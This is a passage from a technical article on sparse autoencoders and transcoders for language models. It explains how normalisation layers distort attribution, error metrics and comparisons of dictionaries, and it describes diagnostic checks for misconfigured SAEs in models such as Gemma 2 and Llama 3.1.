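Letting gradients pass through the division would capture such effects, but the contributions would no longer add up to the score. In the example, multiplying each part's length by its gradient gives 0.384 for the first part and −0.384 for the second, which reflects that the second part lowers the score. The two contributions sum to zero instead of 0.6. This happens for every stream vector, because scaling the whole vector leaves the score unchanged. Freezing the divisor keeps the sum correct but ignores each part's effect on the divisor.

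A transcoder that reads the raw stream needs no frozen divisor for direct connections. In the example, its latent would score 3 both before and after the removal, as the graph predicts. But the removal would change the input to the MLP block that the transcoder stands in for, so the error moves from the attribution to the transcoder's prediction of the block's output.

The natural way to check a graph is to intervene in the real model. Hanna and colleagues repeated a well-known example with Gemma 2 2B, asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph included latents for Texas, which they multiplied by −4. They also set latents for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their usual value. The model's top answer changed from Austin (probability 0.44) to Sacramento (0.30). This supports the interpretation, based on the graph, that the model works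 out the state first. Changes this large can't confirm the sizes of individual edges, since they may also alter the normalisation divisors considerably.

### What post-norm layers add to the path

In Gemma, the latents of a transcoder that predicts v add directly to the residual stream, as the latents of the MLP SAEs do. The direct path from one of these latents to a later MLP block therefore includes only one normalisation divisor. If the transcoder predicted u, the path would also include the post-norm layer's divisor.

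Whatever an attention head copies from another token passes through the attention block's post-norm layer, so tracing a path through attention also requires holding that layer's divisor fixed.

| Path between two transcoder latents | Divisors, pre-norm layers only | Divisors, Gemma with target v | Divisors, Gemma with target u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, at the same token | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Through one attention head | 2 | 3 | 4 |

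Freezing a post-norm divisor is usually riskier than freezing a pre-norm one, because a single latent, though a small part of the residual stream, can be a large part of one block's output. If a latent contributes half the squared norm of a block's output u and is orthogonal to the rest, removing it makes the rest 41 percent larger after normalisation. The same can happen in an attention block when most of the output comes from one source token.

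The division still matters when a transcoder predicts v. Removing one of the transcoder's latents leaves the other latents' contributions unchanged, whereas removing the corresponding part of u in the real block would rescale the rest.

### Connections read from the weights alone

The product w·dᵢ in the attribution formula depends only on the trained weights, not on the prompt, and Dunefsky and colleagues use it to describe how two latents connect in general. Ge and colleagues likewise treat the edge between two latents as constant across inputs. Their formula has no normalisation term, but because they scale each input vector to norm √768, the actual strength of an edge includes a factor of √768 / ‖x‖. This factor is 0.55 when ‖x‖ is 50 and 0.07 when it is 400.

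Leaving out the normalisation divisor doesn't change which earlier latent contributes most at a single token, because all of them share the same divisor. It does affect comparisons of the same connection at different tokens or layers. It also affects lists of the tokens that activate a latent, which Dunefsky and colleagues make by multiplying every token embedding by the latent's encoder direction. This method favours tokens with long embeddings, and normalisation would remove at least part of that advantage.

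Such lists can still be informative. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top entries were endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "owsky". In another case, the researchers tried to identify a latent without looking at any text that activated it. Its strongest inputs came from latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

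Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the weight-based approach to residual-stream SAEs. To estimate how a latent affects the next attention block, they normalise its decoder direction on its own and multiply the result by a head's query or key matrix. When the model runs, it normalises the whole stream, so the latent's contribution is divided by a number that depends on everything else at that token. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their estimate is approximate, because that number cannot be calculated from weights alone.

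To check whether this distorts their results, they ranked latents in Gemma 2 9B by attention score, with and without normalisation, for 128 heads across eight layers. The average rank correlation in each layer was between 0.90 and 0.99 for queries and between 0.88 and 0.98 for keys, where 1 means identical rankings.

This check is weaker than it appears because it doesn't measure the effect of the real divisor, which varies between tokens. Gemma Scope fixes every decoder direction at norm one, so dividing each by its own root mean square multiplies them all by the same number, about 60, and can't change their order. The differences in ranking presumably come from the pre-norm gain. Liu and Deng explain that measuring the real divisor's effect would require running the model on text, which their weight-based method is meant to avoid.

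The normalisation layer's actual divisor affects queries and keys differently. For one query token, a larger divisor shrinks all of its attention scores by the same factor, which makes its attention less concentrated but keeps the order of the keys. Each key token has its own divisor, so a latent with the same value contributes eight times as much to the key of a token with norm 50 as to the key of a token with norm 400. This can change which token the head attends to most.

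Liu and Deng also tested their predictions by running Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents whose weights suggested a strong influence on a particular head's queries and subtracted each one's contribution from the stream. This changed the head's attention far more than removing another latent at the same token whose decoder direction had a similar norm. The median ratio between the two changes was 43 to 2,161, depending on the model and layer. For latents chosen for their influence on keys, it was 9 to 37. Weights alone can therefore pick out strong connections, though each connection's strength in a given text still depends on the divisor.

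## Comparing and checking dictionaries trained at different points

A 1 percent error on the raw residual stream can't be compared directly with a 1 percent error on a block's normalised input. The normalisation layer removes some errors in the raw stream and leaves others, so the two can do different amounts of harm.

### Lengthwise and sideways errors

Suppose a residual stream vector has a norm of 100 and we compare two reconstructions of it. The first points in the same direction but has a norm of 90. The second equals the original plus a perpendicular component of length 10. Both are a distance of 10 from the original, so each has a squared error of 100, or 1 percent of the original's squared norm.

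RMSNorm then gives every vector the same length. The short reconstruction becomes identical to the real normalised vector, so its error drops to zero. The sideways reconstruction points 5.7 degrees away from the original, and rescaling doesn't change its direction, so its error is still 0.99 percent.

In general, let ρ be the norm of the reconstruction divided by the norm of x, and θ the angle between them. Before the normalisation layer, the relative squared error is

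‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² = (1 − ρ)² + 2ρ(1 − cos θ)

The term (1 − ρ)² is the error due to a difference in length. RMSNorm removes it by setting ρ to 1, and with gains of one the error becomes 2(1 − cos θ). LayerNorm also removes any error along the all-ones direction, because it subtracts the mean.

A lengthwise error still matters if the reconstruction replaces the stream itself, because later block outputs turn a shorter stream further.

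The learned gain changes the comparison again. With the earlier vector (1, 5, 7) and gains of (1, 2, 0.5), the reconstructions (1, 4, 7) and (1, 5, 6) both have a raw error of 1.3 percent. After the full normalisation layer, the errors are 2.0 and 0.9 percent, because the gain doubles the second coordinate and halves the third.

Lengthwise error is usually a small part of the total in a healthy SAE. For a Gemma Scope SAE on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an average input norm of 149, an average output norm of 138, and an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between input and output. A token with these average values would have a raw error of about 0.15, of which only 0.006 would be lengthwise. After normalisation with gains of one, the error would be 0.16.

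For a fixed direction, squared error is lowest when ρ equals cos θ. Both are 0.92 here, so the short output isn't a fault either. Scaling every reconstruction up to the input's length would slightly increase the raw error.

The errors measured before and after normalisation may be close for a typical token, but their averages can differ a lot, because raw error gives more weight to tokens with large norms and the gain reweights the coordinates. FVU (the fraction of variance unexplained) differs further because its denominator is the variance around the mean activation. For the layer 12 SAE, the squared error is about 16 percent of the squared norm but the FVU is 0.25, which suggests that the mean activation supplies roughly a third of the mean squared norm. Normalisation can change that share. Gao and colleagues measured error on unit-norm inputs, so their figures aren't comparable with a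 raw-stream FVU.

Cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, does not depend on vector length. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses it as a check on squared error and finds that the two measures rank SAEs similarly within a layer. However, that study already divides squared error by each token's squared norm, so the agreement may not extend to ordinary FVU. Cosine distance on the raw stream also ignores the normalisation layer's gain.

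### A fair test

To find out whether an SAE trained on x or one trained on n better describes what the MLP block in layer 12 receives, a researcher has to measure both reconstructions at the block's input.

1. **Record both vectors on the same tokens.** Take x just after the attention block's addition and n just after the complete pre-norm layer. Apply the same token filter to both.
2. **Match the dictionaries.** Use the same number of latents, the same L0 and the same amount of training. Scale each set of activations by its own constant, tune the learning rate separately, and train several random seeds.
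3. **Normalise the raw reconstruction.** Pass x̂ through the model's own pre-norm layer, with the divisor recomputed from x̂. Using the saved divisor from x would leave the lengthwise error in.
4. **Measure the error against n.** Compare Norm(x̂) and the other SAE's output, n̂, with the real n, using one denominator for both.
5. **Replace the input to the same block.** Give the MLP block either Norm(x̂) or n̂, and leave the real x in the stream. The results are x + F(Norm(x̂)) and x + F(n̂).
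6. **Compare the predictions.** Measure delta loss and KL divergence from the original predictions. Also measure the error in the MLP output, since a single block may have little effect on the final prediction.
7. **Probe both sets of latents.** Use the same labelled datasets, and repeat the test with the raw SAE's latent values divided by each token's norm.

An SAE's measured performance depends on the text used to test it. Lieberum and colleagues found the lowest delta loss on mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They also found that reconstruction error started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens of a sequence, so an SAE tested on short passages can look better than the same SAE tested on long ones. He and colleagues tested SAEs trained on 1,024-token sequences on documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last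 1,024 positions, the error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

Matching L0 is just as important for judging interpretability. When Naihin and Stambler increased the number of active latents from 10 to 160, the share of the standard SAE's latents that a language model could describe well enough to predict fell from 53 to 18 percent. The effect of a difference in L0 could easily be mistaken for an effect of the recording point.

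Errors of the same size at n can affect the model's output differently, so measuring their size isn't enough. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Random directions are an unrealistic baseline, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. With baselines that accounted for this, the gap mostly shrank, and at layer 6 it nearly vanished, but the result varied considerably between layers.

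Matching predictions isn't enough either. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. At layer 6, such an SAE needed 27.5 active latents per token to reach a delta loss of 0.144, while an ordinary SAE needed 69.4 to reach 0.145. But the activations at later layers were much further from the originals, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. A version that also penalised errors at later layers avoided most of this divergence and needed 36.8 latents for a delta loss of 0.125. Recording the error at a few later layers during step 6 is therefore worthwhile.

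Probing accuracy should be compared with a baseline from the model's own activations. For the layer 12 SAE, Neuronpedia lists an accuracy of 0.76 with the best single latent and 0.65 with the best single coordinate of those activations. The normalisation gain could make individual coordinates of n more or less informative than those of x, so the baseline should be measured for both.

This test favours the SAE trained on n, which used all its capacity on the vector being measured. The raw-stream SAE also had to encode the token's norm and content that this block may ignore. In a second test, the researcher can convert n̂ back to the stream's coordinates, using the gains and the saved root mean square, and replace the whole stream with the result. For a fair comparison, the researcher should also rescale the raw reconstruction to the true norm. The conversion divides by the gains, so a gain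 of 0.001 makes an error in that coordinate a thousand times larger. An SAE that works well for the block could therefore be useless for the stream.

### The missing head-to-head

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a matched comparison of SAEs trained before and after normalisation. The closest model is Naihin and Stambler's experiment, which matched data, dictionary size, L0 and training budget, but varied the encoder's scoring rule and used only the residual stream. The recording point for the Bird-MAE SAEs was moved to get rid of dead latents, but no matched comparison was published. Linear probes on raw and normalised GPT-2 vectors differ only slightly, but this doesn't show how SAEs would compare, because a probe, unlike an SAE, can absorb a gain.

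Converting an existing SAE is not a substitute for training two. When Naihin and Stambler applied cosine scoring to a standard SAE that was already trained, L0 rose from 80 to 500 and the variance explained fell by 18 to 33 percent. In another run, L0 fell to 55 instead. Ten million tokens of further training repaired the reconstruction, but the set of live latents hardly changed, and the new decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with the old ones. An SAE adapted this way would mostly keep the features it learned at the original recording point.

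In their main result, SAEs that were nearly equal in reconstruction and predictions differed widely in probing, which is also a reason not to stop at step 6.

### Delta loss at different recording points

Comparing a residual-stream SAE with an MLP or attention SAE is even harder, because the reconstructions replace very different amounts of the model's state. In Gemma Scope, residual-stream SAEs have the highest delta loss at roughly equal FVU, and McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

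Lieberum and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a single block's output is usually a small part of the residual stream. As evidence, they note that replacing the stream with its mean harms the model far more than replacing one block's output with its mean.

Neuronpedia lists a mean squared error of 1.54 per coordinate for the layer 12 stream SAE, which over 2,304 coordinates puts the reconstruction about 60 away from the real vector. If the post-norm gains were one, the whole MLP output would have norm 48, so deleting it would move the stream less than replacing the stream with this healthy SAE's reconstruction does. A larger shift doesn't always do more damage, but a higher delta loss for the stream clearly doesn't mean that its dictionary is worse.

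Some benchmarks correct for this by dividing by the harm from removing the activation altogether:

loss score = (loss after removal − loss with SAE) / (loss after removal − original loss)

For the layer 12 SAE, the original loss is 2.94, the loss with the SAE is 3.05, and the loss after removal is 12.44, which gives a score of 0.99. A loss of 12.44 is about what the model would get by giving all of its roughly 256,000 tokens equal probability, so almost any working SAE scores well against it. If removing an MLP output raised the loss by only 0.10, and an SAE on that output raised it by 0.02, that SAE would score only 0.80, even though its delta loss is less than a fifth of the layer 12 SAE's. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure compares recording points fairly.

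He and colleagues write that their residual-stream SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B generally did better than the others on sparsity, explained variance and delta loss, but their plots don't support the claim about delta loss. The delta-loss scale runs from about 0.05 to above 1 for the residual stream, compared with about 0.001 to 0.01 for attention outputs and 0.02 to 0.2 for MLP outputs. On those numbers, Llama follows the same pattern as Gemma.

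Depth has a similar effect within the residual stream. In the same collection, the plotted delta losses are about 0.1 to 0.2 at layer 7 and 0.3 to 0.5 at layer 23, although the SAEs at layer 23 explain at least as much of the variance. Two SAEs with equal FVU can therefore differ severalfold in how much they raise the model's loss, even when both are trained on the raw stream.

### Rescaling a chat model's activations

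Rescaling a chat model's activations to suit a base-model SAE did not help in the Gemma 2 9B test mentioned earlier. Lieberum and colleagues also compared the base-model SAEs with SAEs trained on the chat model, using 1,024 responses written by the chat model.

Without any rescaling, the base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as those trained on the chat model, but the gap in FVU was larger. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Failing to reconstruct those new features would raise FVU more than loss.

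The drop in L0 after rescaling implies that the chat activations were longer on average, because shortening vectors takes some latents below their thresholds. Rescaling mainly moved each SAE to a sparser point on nearly the same curve of L0 against FVU. Leaving the activations at their natural size is better for this pair of models.

Delta loss can be misleading on chat data. Inserting a base-model SAE into a chat model sometimes lowered the loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that instruction training doesn't teach a model to predict what users will write, so the chat model's own predictions are a weak baseline there. He and colleagues report that, at the same L0, one SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 in the base Llama model but by only 0.090 in the chat model. They attribute this to chat tasks being less sensitive to disturbance, and don't take it as evidence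 that the SAE fits the chat model better. Their SAEs transferred well at every layer except the last, just before the final normalisation.

### Checking a downloaded SAE

Scaling activations incorrectly or recording them at the wrong point often produces no error message, because the vectors still have the right number of coordinates. Checking L0, FVU, and the ratio of output norm to input norm catches most of these mistakes. The healthy figures in the table are those Neuronpedia lists for the layer 12 SAE. The other rows are predictions from the arithmetic of a JumpReLU SAE, and they compare the output with the vector actually supplied.

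| Mistake | L0 | FVU | Output norm / input norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma 2 2B, layer 12) | 80 | 0.25 | 0.92 (138 / 149) |
| Wrong constant, vectors too short | Falls | Rises, slowly at first | Usually falls, then exceeds 1 once the decoder bias dominates |
| Wrong constant, vectors too long | Rises, possibly to thousands | Rises, possibly far above 1 | Rises, possibly to several times the healthy value |
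| Gain folded when it shouldn't be, or the reverse | Can move either way | Rises | No fixed pattern |
| Wrong side of a post-norm layer | Can move either way; on u, follows each token's norm | Rises; on u, mostly because of the longest tokens | No fixed pattern; on u, differs widely between tokens |
| Scaling applied twice | Near zero, or the same few latents on every token | Far above 1 | Often far above 1 |

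A small error in the scaling constant is easy to miss in FVU, as the chat-model test shows, and L0 is the better warning. A large error is obvious. If an SAE built for vectors of norm 1 receives raw vectors of norm 149, its thresholds become negligible and nearly every latent with a positive score activates, which could be about 8,000 of the 16,384. If the encoder and decoder used the same random unit directions, the output would be about four times as long as the input. A true TopK SAE would hide part of this problem because its L0 is fixed.

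**A script may apply the scaling twice.** The released Gemma Scope SAEs already contain the scaling constant, so they take raw vectors as input. If a script divides these vectors by 149 first, the input has norm 1 while the biases and thresholds remain at full size. The latents then depend almost entirely on the biases, and the output is nearly the same vector for every token. If that vector has norm 50, the ratio of output norm to input norm is 50. Comparing the output with the original raw vectors would make the mistake look milder, but the FVU can't fall below 1 when the output is constant. Under Anthropic's convention, an extra scaling step would reduce the typical norm from 149 to 48, so the mistake would look like an ordinary error in the scaling constant.

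Confusing normalised vectors from before and after the gain affects SAEs and transcoders that read normalised inputs. Folding a pre-norm gain in an RMSNorm model doesn't change the raw stream, so it can't explain bad results from a residual-stream SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, the rescaled vector has norm 48 on every token before the gain, so norms that vary between tokens indicate that the gain is included. The error can be serious. In the earlier example, the vectors before and after the gain, (0.2, 1, 1.4) and (0.2, 2, 0.7), are 35 degrees apart, while a cosine of 0.92 corresponds to only 23 degrees.

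MLP output vectors have a limited range of norms after the post-norm layer, but before it, two tokens' vectors can differ tenfold in norm. If an SAE trained after the layer is applied before it, too few latents activate on the short vectors and too many on the long ones. The average L0 may still look normal, but plotting L0 against the input norm would reveal the problem.

Rescaling the inputs can distinguish scale errors from other errors. The test is to multiply the inputs by a range of factors, such as 0.01 to 100, run the SAE, divide each output by the same factor and calculate FVU. If FVU falls to a normal level at a factor other than one, the scaling constant is wrong and that factor corrects it. If no factor helps, the vector probably comes from the wrong place or has the wrong gain. Number format is an unlikely cause, since Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference between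 32-bit and bfloat16 precision.

The reference values apply to one SAE and one set of tokens. Neuronpedia measured them on 128-token passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. Another layer can have a very different norm, and including the start token can raise the average sharply. Calculating the norm ratio separately for short and long tokens also helps, because a good average can hide the reconstruction failures that some standard SAEs show on the longest ones.
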